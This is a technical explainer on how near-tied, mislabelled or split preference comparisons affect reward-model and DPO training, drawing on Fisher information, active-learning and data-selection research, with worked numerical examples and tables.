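# Are uncertain preference comparisons noise or the most informative training data?

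## What a preference comparison is and the different ways it can be uncertain

A preference comparison is a judgement about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models collect many of these judgements and train on them, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It dates back to at least 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it popular in 2022.

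Many of these comparisons are close calls, and researchers disagree about what to do with them. Some treat them as noise to remove or repair before training. Others seek them out, arguing that a model learns little from easy comparisons because it can already predict the results. They disagree partly because people use "uncertain" to describe several different situations.

### Collecting comparisons

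An annotator typically reads a prompt and two responses and marks a point on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, gives a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Other datasets build comparisons from ratings. UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model rated the responses, paired the top-scoring response to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-scoring one. For a mathematics problem, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without needing a judge.

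All of these routes produce a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). Developers usually reduce even answers on the eight-point scale to a single bit before training, so a pair the annotator hesitated over looks the same as one that took no thought. "Chosen" is also relative, so if both responses are wrong, it means only that one is less wrong than the other.

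### From a label to a loss

To learn from such pairs, developers need an assumption that links labels to quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

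The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference counts: adding ten to both rewards changes nothing.

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a new final layer, that outputs an estimate $r_\phi$ of this reward. Developers train it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

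$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response at 2 and the rejected one at 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the label is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the annotator had picked the other response, the same scores would give the label a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

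In classic RLHF a second stage follows. The developer trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward, subject to a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model, normally the same model as it stood before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that does without the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the ideal language model for the second stage has a closed form:

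$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model produces response $y$, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one:

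$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6, the difference in implicit reward is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$. This gives the same probability of 0.73 and loss of 0.31 as before.

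There are two ways to measure how close a pair is. The explicit margin is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, according to a separate reward model or rater. The implicit margin is the same subtraction with DPO's implicit rewards. An implicit margin depends on the model being trained as well as on the pair. Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has an implicit margin of zero.

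The two margins can favour different answers. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show a pair from a public dataset for which a reward model scored the incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's implicit margin was −5.5, in favour of the correct answer. Researchers often ignore the sign of a margin and use only its size. Both margins for this pair would then be large and suggest that the label was reliable, although it was wrong.

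### Four pairs

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic and averaged the ten margins for each pair. One pair they print, which we will call the running pair, begins with a request for help with an outdoor running routine. The two responses are almost equally good. One asks what kind of running the person is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The average margin is 0.0027, which corresponds to a probability of 50.07%.

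*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of responses to someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response says in 53 words that it depends on the person, and the other goes through the factors in 356 words. Annotators split over how much detail they want. The responses are clearly different, and people on either side may hold their view firmly without being mistaken.

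In the study pair, also from Wang and colleagues, the prompt is a question about how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is only a remark that this is a tough one. The rejected response recommends breaking the material into parts, setting aside time each day and getting enough rest. Almost any careful reader would reverse the label. The average margin is −5.86. A reward model with that margin gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.3%, and the pair's loss is 5.86, more than eight times that of the running pair.

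In a hypothetical comparison, a prompt asks for a sentence to be translated into Northern Sami, and one response is correct while the other is badly wrong. A fluent speaker would pick the right one at once, but a reward model trained on hardly any Northern Sami would have little basis for choosing.

A model may therefore put the running, necklace and Sami pairs all near 50%, although they have almost nothing else in common. It may also give a confident prediction for pairs like these. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often strongly favor one response when annotators disagree, and a model with no knowledge of a language can still give one translation a high score because of its length or punctuation.

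### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a bad record

Statisticians separate aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data anyone collects, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to a lack of data and shrinks as labels come in. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, applies a standard decomposition to preference labels. Let $Y$ be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, let $X$ be the prompt with its two responses, and let $\theta$ range over the reward models that remain plausible given the data so far:

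$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X;\theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X;\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

For the running pair, suppose every plausible model predicts 0.5. The predictions are identical, so the epistemic part is zero and the whole variance of 0.25 is aleatoric. For the Sami pair, suppose half the plausible models predict 0.95 and half predict 0.05. The average is again 0.5 and the total variance is again 0.25, but about 0.20 of it is epistemic and only 0.05 is aleatoric. Neither the average prediction nor a single model can distinguish the two cases, so researchers train ensembles, which are several models for the same task, and look at how much their predictions differ.

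| Pair | Probability a model may give the recorded label | Source of the trouble | Effect of ten more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | About 50% | The responses are nearly equal (aleatoric) | They confirm a tie |
| Necklace | About 50%, if the model has learned the split | People want different things (aleatoric) | They measure the split more exactly |
| Study | Under 1% | The recorded label is wrong | They outvote the error |
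| Sami | About 50% on average across plausible models | The model lacks data (epistemic) | They settle the answer |

The running and necklace pairs both count as aleatoric, and the Bradley-Terry model treats each as a fair coin toss. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, advises that when aleatoric uncertainty dominates, measuring more about each example is more promising than collecting more labels. For the necklace pair, that means learning about the user. A system that knew whether this user likes short answers could predict the preference quite well, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for a model that sees only the text. Knowing such facts about the user would not help much with the running pair.

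The study pair fits neither category well, because the reward models are confident and the error is in the record. How to describe it depends on what a researcher assumes about the true preference behind a label. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) makes the common assumption that each pair has one true preference, with probability 1, and that some process flips labels at a rate below one half. On that assumption, pairs like the necklace pair do not exist, and anyone who disagrees with the true preference has made an error. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instead lets the true preference rate $\eta$ take any value and shows that the implicit margin with the lowest expected DPO loss is $\log \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. This margin is about 0.85 for a 70–30 split and zero for an even split,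 so a model that ends training with no preference on the necklace pair is correct.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts data quality problems into heterogeneity among annotators, distinguishability of responses, and noise. These correspond quite well to the necklace, running and study pairs. The Sami pair fits none of these categories, which is reasonable for a list of faults in data, because its label may be perfect and the gap is in the model.

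### Choosing what to label and choosing what to train on

Filtering removes pairs from a dataset that already has labels. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples to send to annotators, ranking them by a score called the acquisition function. Both may start from a margin close to zero, and the literature sometimes treats evidence about one as conclusive about the other.

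A developer who filters labelled data can compare each label with the margin. The study pair stands out at −5.86 because someone has recorded the worse response as chosen. Before labelling, neither response has been chosen, so the margin has a size but no meaningful sign. An acquisition function that looks for close calls would skip the study pair, whose responses are 5.86 apart, as too easy to be worth paying to label. It would rank the running, necklace and Sami pairs together at the top. One that ranked by epistemic uncertainty alone would pick out the Sami pair. The developer who filters has also already paid for every label and is deciding whether to use it, whereas the active learner is deciding whether to buy it.

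The argument for treating close comparisons as noise is that their labels reveal little. Wang and colleagues take human choices to be a noisy reflection of an underlying truth. When they had GPT-4 relabel a held-out set, it agreed with the original label on about 54% of pairs with margins near zero, barely better than chance. Yet the training loss treats every label as correct. With one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training pushes equally good responses apart, and the model has to use some accidental feature to distinguish them. Mislabelled pairs do more damage because they teach the opposite of what people want. Such pairs can be deleted, but their labels can also be adjusted. Wang and colleagues flip labels they believe to be wrong and soften those on ambiguous pairs. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts pairs during training into clean, flipped and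 tied ones and corrects the signal for each.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label because they are the most ambiguous. They want a model that identifies the better response in every pair, and they put a confidence interval around each estimated margin. If the interval lies wholly above zero, the winner is clear, however wide the interval is, and another label is unnecessary. If the interval straddles zero, the winner is still uncertain, and another label can change the answer. They explicitly assume that every pair has a true margin different from zero and that one set of parameters governs all the labels, which rules out exact ties and groups of people with opposite tastes. Not all active learning methods look for near-ties. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026)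 uses uncertainty estimates to choose responses, but its two new selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

The choice matters partly because preference data is expensive. Lambert says a smaller contract for human preference data, delivered over about six weeks, costs about $500,000, and he thinks developers have probably spent millions on comparisons that no final model used. Melikidze and colleagues report matching or beating conventional datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. They see the greatest need in expert fields and in languages with few resources, where annotators are scarce.

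How a developer handles split pairs also determines whose preferences a model learns. If 60% of people favour the long necklace answer, recording the majority vote trains the model towards length. If the developer drops split pairs, the model's habits of length depend on the remaining pairs. Keeping every annotator's label preserves the evidence that 40% disagreed. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) ask whether the reward should represent an average person, a subgroup, each individual, or some robust aggregate. A rule for handling close pairs partly answers that question, even if its designer only meant to clean the data. Language models now do part of the judging too, although Lambert writes that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive moat. A single model that labels each pair once never produces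 a split vote, so a necklace pair looks as settled as any other in its dataset.

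## What the mathematics says a close comparison can teach

Arguments for labelling near-ties and arguments for distrusting them both start from the gap between the two responses' rewards. But how much a developer can learn from a label also depends on how much the responses themselves differ, and two very different responses can earn the same reward.

### The information in one label

Suppose the reward is linear. Each response has a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, and its reward is their weighted sum, $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$. This assumption still allows for neural networks, because the features can be the output of a network's second-to-last layer, with $w$ as the weights of the last one. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) treat reward models this way in *Reviving The Classics*.

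Write $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ for the difference in features. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of preferring the first response $p = \sigma(w^\top d)$. Let $Y$ again be the label, 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. The log-likelihood of one label, and its gradient with respect to the weights, are

$$\ell(w) = Y \log p + (1-Y)\log(1-p), \qquad \nabla_w \ell = (Y - p)\,d$$

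At the true weights $Y$ averages to $p$, so the gradient averages to zero. Its variance is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter:

$$\mathcal{I}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)^2\big]\,dd^\top = p(1-p)\,dd^\top$$

Information from independent labels adds up. With many labels, the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. For a single weight, the standard error is therefore about one over the square root of the total.

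Take one feature with a true weight of 1:

| Feature difference | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.0025 | About 40,000 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.42 | About 240 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 | About 230 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.09 | About 1,100 |

The near-duplicate has the most uncertain label but is by far the least informative pair. One label on the pair with a difference of 2 gives as much information as nearly 170 labels on the near-duplicate. If the weight were 2 instead of 1, the probability for the near-duplicate would move from 0.52 to 0.55, which takes a huge number of labels to detect. For the pair with a difference of 2, it would move from 0.88 to 0.98. At a difference of 6, annotators almost always agree under either weight, so their agreement doesn't help distinguish the two weights.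 Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner.

With one feature, a comparison is most informative at $p \approx 0.92$, whatever the size of the weight. The best pairs are therefore fairly clear ones, on which about one annotator in twelve picks the worse response.

A second feature changes this. Let both features have a weight of 1, and let the first response be ahead by 2 on one feature and behind by 2 on the other. The rewards are equal, $p$ is 0.5, and the information is

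$$0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The information is 2 along the direction of the trade-off, where one weight rises as the other falls. That is more than four times the best value in the table. If the differences were 0.1 and −0.1, $p$ would still be exactly 0.5, but the information would be 0.005, or 400 times smaller. A near-duplicate and a trade-off can both have a $p$ of 0.5, so a developer who sees only $p$ cannot tell them apart.

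The two responses in the running pair are almost duplicates. The necklace pair looks much more like a trade-off, since one response is short and the other thorough. Its labels measure how much extra length these annotators will accept for more detail. If 60% choose the long answer, that split is information about $w$, at least for a developer who wants one reward for everybody.

The Sami pair shows where the calculation can fail. The formula uses the model's features, so if those features barely differ between a correct and a garbled sentence in Northern Sami, $d$ is small and the formula ranks the pair with the near-duplicates. Shen and colleagues list this dependence on informative features as a limitation of their method.

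### Choosing a set of pairs

With several features the information is a matrix, so a developer needs a rule for comparing sets of pairs. A D-optimal design is the set whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and that its volume shrinks as the determinant grows. Labelling the trade-off pair above twice gives a determinant of zero. The developer learns how the two features trade off against each other but not whether both weights are large or small, so the ellipse is infinitely long in one direction. If the second label goes instead to a pair in which one response is ahead by 1 on both features, the determinant rises to 0.42. That pair has a $p$ of 0.88 and information of only 0.21, but it provides information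 in the direction the first pair misses.

Entropy sampling, which picks the pairs with $p$ closest to 0.5, would have the trade-off pair labeled twice. It would pick two near-duplicates just as readily. Liu and colleagues object that it targets uncertainty about individual predictions and does not account for how well the labels cover the space of weights. Shen and colleagues compare it with the D-optimal rule on a toy reward with two peaks on a plane. Entropy sampling mostly compared points with similar rewards, much as random sampling did. The D-optimal rule chose varied points and often compared many of them with a single anchor.

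The calculation is partly circular, because the best set depends on $p$, and $p$ depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, a term that *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) traces back to 1953. The usual remedy is to plug in the current estimate, collect some labels and estimate again. Liu and colleagues prove that their version of this procedure approaches the best design as the number of labels grows, provided the linear model is right. Some earlier methods need no estimate because they drop the factor $p(1-p)$. But they would value the pair with a difference of 6 at nine times the pair with a difference of 2, when it is worth about a fifth as much.

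Liu and colleagues also choose which annotator to ask. They give each annotator a rationality $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) that multiplies the reward difference, so $p = \sigma(\beta w^\top d)$ and the information becomes $\beta^2 p(1-p)\,dd^\top$. A more rational annotator picks the better response more often. They prove that the most rational annotator is not always the most informative. On the earlier pair with a difference of 2, for example, an annotator with $\beta = 1$ provides information of 0.42, while one with $\beta = 3$ provides only 0.09. The more rational annotator almost never picks the worse response, so the labels show which response is better but give little information about how much better it is. On the trade-off pair, the more rational annotator provides more information, 18 compared with 2. This suggests sending close trade-offs to the most rational annotators,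 but doing so requires knowing each annotator's $\beta$, which the main theory takes as given.

### Why some preferences show only near the boundary

Fisher information shows that comparisons involving trade-offs are an efficient way to learn preferences. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that in one setting close decisions are necessary. An observer watches a person who must make yes-or-no decisions without being certain which answer is right. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $q$ be the probability, given the test results, that the patient is having one. Treating a patient who isn't having one incurs a loss of $c$, and failing to treat one who is incurs a loss of $1-c$. The observer wants to learn $c$, which expresses how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

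Let $q$ be the probability that a patient is ill, $c$ the loss from treating a healthy patient, and $1-c$ the loss from leaving an ill one untreated. Treatment has an expected loss of $c(1-q)$, and doing nothing has an expected loss of $(1-c)q$. A doctor who minimises expected loss therefore treats when $q \geq c$, so learning the doctor's preferences means finding the threshold $c$. Suppose it is 0.2. If the doctor treats a patient whose probability of illness is 0.95 and sends home one at 0.01, we learn only that the threshold is between those two values. If the doctor treats a patient at 0.21 and sends home one at 0.19, we learn that it is between 0.19 and 0.21.

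Let $p_c$ be roughly the density of patients whose $q$ lies near the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after seeing

$$m \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions. The proof is short. The observer needs one patient just above the threshold and one just below, each within $\epsilon$ of it, and the chance of not meeting such patients falls exponentially with $m$. If $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 74 decisions locate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738.

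No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If every case is clear, so that $q$ is always 0 or 1, no number of decisions is enough, because doctors with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 behave identically. The results also extend to doctors who ignore some of the evidence. If the observer knows which evidence they ignore, the formula keeps the same form. Otherwise, the theorem needs a further smoothness condition and many more decisions, in a number that grows with $1/\epsilon^2$.

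Mindermann et al. and Bıyık et al. had both designed methods that favour questions the person can answer with little uncertainty, on the grounds that people answer them more reliably and the learner benefits. Laidlaw and Russell reply that these findings are compatible with their own. They concede that decisions near the threshold are probably the hardest for people to make, but argue that an observer who never sees any cannot determine the preference exactly. A designer therefore has to balance how easy the questions are to answer against how precisely the answers identify the preference.

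How much of this applies to preference pairs depends on what makes a decision close. For the doctor at the threshold, treating and not treating have very different consequences whose expected harms happen to balance. The decision is close because of this trade-off, so the theorem doesn't support collecting near-duplicates. The doctor also makes no random errors, which is why an observer learns so little from clear cases. Under the Bradley-Terry model, clear pairs provide some information because how often the weaker response wins indicates the size of the gap. This accounts for the 0.09 at a difference of 6. The observer also knows $q$ for every patient, while developers have no such number for a pair of responses.

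Near-ties look worst when the goal is to name the better response in every pair. To be right 95% of the time, a majority vote needs about 1,100 labels when the feature difference is 0.1, but only three when it is 2. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves more generally that, in a worst case where all the data come from nearly tied pairs, the number of labels needed to predict true preferences grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

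With shared weights, a developer can often avoid that labeling. In the one-feature example, a handful of labels on pairs with a difference of 2 would show that the weight is positive. The developer could then infer which of two near-duplicates is better, the one with more of the feature, without labeling that pair. More generally, Ge and colleagues prove that a learner that can construct any pair it likes can recover the weights efficiently, even from noisy answers, whereas one that must take pairs as they come may fail to recover them even from perfect answers. Language-model developers are somewhere between, since they can sample many responses and choose among them, but cannot construct one with exactly the features they want.

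### The argument for large margins

When a dataset already has labels and some may be wrong, *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the pairs with large margins.

They again assume a linear reward with true weights $w^*$, and suppose that whoever labels the data uses a slightly wrong reward. The probability of the recorded preference is then $\sigma(w^{*\top} d + \zeta)$, where $d$ now runs from the rejected response to the chosen one. The term $\zeta$ is an error from outside the model, which might come from a careless annotator or a flawed reward model. The true margin $w^{*\top} d$ is positive, and the errors are small by comparison. The developer fits $w$ with the usual loss, unaware of $\zeta$.

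The logistic curve flattens above zero, so an error that raises the margin changes the probability less than an equal error that lowers it. With a true margin of 2 and equally likely errors of +1 and −1, the probability is 0.95 or 0.73, which averages 0.84. Without errors, it would be 0.88. A model that fits the average therefore learns a margin of 1.67 instead of 2. Deng and colleagues call this effect parameter shrinkage. In the extreme case, where the errors are far larger than the reward, the labels are coin flips and the best fit is $w = 0$.

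Selecting pairs with large measured margins has the opposite effect. First, an error seldom reverses a clear preference. An error of −2 raises the chance of a reversed label from 0.2% to 1.8% when the true margin is 6, but from 27% to 73% when it is 1. Second, a pair with a large measured margin is more likely to have a positive $\zeta$, so the selected pairs exaggerate the true preference. Deng and colleagues call the result parameter inflation and propose using it to offset the shrinkage. They add that inflation has no natural limit if some set of weights ranks every selected pair correctly, because the loss keeps falling as those weights grow. Training therefore needs regularisation or early stopping.

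The argument does not establish that shrinkage is harmful. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, every ranking stays the same, and in DPO the developer could restore the original policy by lowering $\beta$ by that factor. Uneven shrinkage does damage because it changes the features' relative weights.

The argument also depends on how the errors arise. In the table, a model fits each pair's margin separately. The middle column uses the ±1 error from above, and the right-hand column assumes that 10% of labels are reversed at random, regardless of the margin.

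| True margin | Fitted margin with a reward error of ±1 | Fitted margin with 10% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 5.57 | 2.18 |

Errors in the reward reduce the clearest pair's margin by only 7% and the closest pair's by about 21%, which supports keeping clear pairs. Random reversals, however, reduce the clearest pair's margin by almost two thirds. Such reversals occur when annotators click the wrong button or a dataset is processed incorrectly.

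Large-margin selection can survive random reversals for a different reason. If the margin comes from a source other than the label in question, a reversed label on a clear pair gives a large negative margin, as with the study pair, and Deng and colleagues exclude negative margins. Reversed labels are therefore easiest to find among clear pairs. This protection depends on the margin being accurate. In the example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model scores a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the alternative, so selection by explicit margin alone would keep the bad label and rank it highly.

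### The argument for small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite selection. They take the implicit margin of a pair, which they call the gap, as a measure of difficulty and keep the pairs where it is smallest. Their main argument concerns the size of the gradient. Writing $\Delta$ for the implicit margin, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, and its gradient has magnitude

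$$\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}\right\| = \sigma(-\Delta)\,\left\|\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right\|$$

The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so pairs with small gaps move the model more. Qi and colleagues add that the entropy of the predicted preference is highest at a gap of zero, and conclude that pairs with small gaps contain the most information.

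They show that the weight approaches 1 as the gap goes to minus infinity, so their statement that it reaches its maximum of one half at a gap of zero is true only if gaps cannot be negative. They treat negative gaps as signs of an inverted preference and assume that well-aligned data have none. But their selection rule sorts pairs by the signed gap, so the most negative come first. If a model had a margin of −5.86 on the study pair, that pair would get a weight of 0.997, about twice that of the running pair, and the rule would select it earlier. The wrongly labeled pair in the example from Huang and colleagues, with its implicit margin of −5.5, would also get a weight near 1 and be selected early. Pairs whose labels the model confidently contradicts get the largest gradient weights. In some of these pairs the label is right and the model is wrong, and training on them is valuable, but the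 size of the gradient does not distinguish them from pairs with wrong labels.

There is a further problem at a gap of zero itself. Suppose a share $\eta$ of annotators would choose the response recorded as chosen. Averaged over the labels they might give, the gradient of the loss is

$$\big(\sigma(\Delta) - \eta\big)\,\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}$$

For a true 50% split and a gap of zero, this is zero. Each label has a weight of 0.5, but half of the labels push the gap up and half push it down. If a model already predicts the split correctly, training on the pair does not change its prediction on average. The next table applies this to the four pairs from earlier, with assumed values of $\eta$.

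| Pair | Gap | Assumed $\eta$ | Weight on the recorded label | Weight averaged over many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Necklace | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Study | −5.86 | 1% | 0.997 | Under 0.01 |
| Sami | 0 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The Sami pair is the only one where a large gradient from a single label reflects something the model would keep learning from many labels. The gradient argument holds for gaps in the model's knowledge, but not for real ties or wrong labels.

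The weight is also only one of the two factors in the formula. The other, $\partial \Delta / \partial \theta$, is small when the responses are nearly identical, because any change to the model affects both in much the same way. In the linear example, this factor is the feature difference, so the near-duplicate has a gradient of $0.475 \times 0.1 \approx 0.05$, and the pair with a difference of 2 has one of $0.12 \times 2 \approx 0.24$. The clearer pair moves the model about five times as much, despite its smaller weight. Entropy has a similar weakness as a measure of information. The label on the running pair has a full bit of entropy, but almost all of it is due to chance.

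Finally, Qi and colleagues compute the gaps with a separate model that has already gone through preference training. The target model's implicit margins all start at zero, so at the first step every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5. The gradient argument therefore applies to the target model only later in training, and only to the extent that its gaps come to resemble the separate model's. Small-gap selection may still work in practice, but any success would need a different explanation.

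### When hard examples pay

Whether to prefer hard or easy examples may also depend on how much data there is. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied this for classifiers in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, using a model simple enough to solve. A teacher perceptron, which classifies inputs by the sign of a weighted sum, labels random inputs. A student trains briefly on them, and the smaller its margin on an example, the harder that example is considered. The developer then keeps a fraction of the examples and trains a new student on only those.

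Which examples are best to keep depends on the ratio of examples to parameters. When the original dataset is large, keeping the hardest examples gives a much lower test error than keeping a random subset of the same size. When it is small, keeping the hardest is worse than random, and keeping the easiest is best. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, while hard ones supply detail that a student with little data can't use yet and overfits to. They found the same switch when they trained a standard image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, with difficulty measured by the average error of a small ensemble early in training.

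When data is abundant, discarding easy examples can help a lot. In the perceptron model, the error is normally inversely proportional to the number of examples. If the developer discards a growing share of easy examples as the original dataset grows, the error can fall exponentially or faster with the number kept.

Two features of the perceptron model favour hard examples more than preference data would. First, the teacher's labels contain no noise, so even an example right beside the boundary is labelled correctly, whereas a Bradley-Terry annotator would label it almost at random. Second, the inputs are random vectors in a space of very many dimensions, where nearly all vectors have about the same length. If the input stands for the feature difference $d$, a small margin can then only mean that large differences cancel out, so every hard example in the theory is a trade-off and none is a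 near-duplicate.

It is also unclear whether data for preference training counts as scarce or abundant in this sense. SHP, one of the datasets Qi and colleagues use, has 385,000 pairs, far fewer than the billions of parameters in a typical language model, which suggests scarcity. But a pretrained model already has much of the coarse knowledge that easy examples provide, which suggests abundance.

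### The assumptions behind the opposite conclusions

The results are mostly compatible, because they answer different questions about different kinds of label.

| Source | Pairs favoured | Assumption about labels | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Varied pairs with large feature differences and no foregone result | They follow the Bradley-Terry model | Precise weights |
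| Laidlaw and Russell | Decisions near the threshold | The person makes no random errors | The exact trade-off |
| Deng and colleagues | Large margins | Small errors distort the reward behind each label | Weights that have not shrunk |
| Qi and colleagues | Small implicit margins | No recorded preference is inverted | Large gradients |
| Sorscher and colleagues | Hard ones if data are plentiful, easy ones if scarce | All are correct | Low test error |

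Changing one assumption can alter a ranking drastically. If 10% of labels are reversed at random, and the developer knows this and corrects the loss for it, the Fisher information from the trade-off pair falls from 2 to 1.28. At a feature difference of 2 it falls from 0.42 to 0.18, and at a difference of 6 from 0.09 to 0.0015. The clearest pair loses the largest share because its information came from rare upsets, and nearly all the upsets are now mistakes. If the errors fall mainly on close pairs instead, because people find those hard, the trade-off pair loses the largest share. Which of these happens depends on the annotators and can't be derived mathematically.

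## Why human annotators disagree

Two people who compare the same pair of responses usually agree between 60% and 80% of the time. They may disagree because one of them is careless, the comparison is hard, the prompt or the instructions are unclear, they want different things, or one of them has no preference. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

### Measured agreement

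*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the conversations that the running and study pairs come from. Anthropic's researchers relabelled about 320 test comparisons and agreed with the crowd workers, people hired online for piecework, about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Anthropic had selected the workers for the quality of their writing, without checking how often they agreed with others, and let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful. Bai and colleagues suspect that the 320 comparisons were an unusually poor sample. But the dataset also leaves out every comparison on which the worker reported only the weakest preference, so the 63% doesn't cover the comparisons that workers found closest.

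*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports higher agreement for InstructGPT. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They had passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and skipped prompts whose meaning was very unclear. A second group that took no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test probably doesn't explain the higher agreement.

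Very different populations could produce an agreement rate of 73%. Here are three imaginary ones:

| Imaginary population | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice | The majority of three people agrees with a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors: every pair has a right answer, and each person misses it 16% of the time | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Guessing: 45% of pairs are obvious, and people toss a coin on the rest | 73% | 73% | 73% |
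| Two camps: 84% of people have one taste and 16% have the opposite taste | 73% | 100% | 79% |

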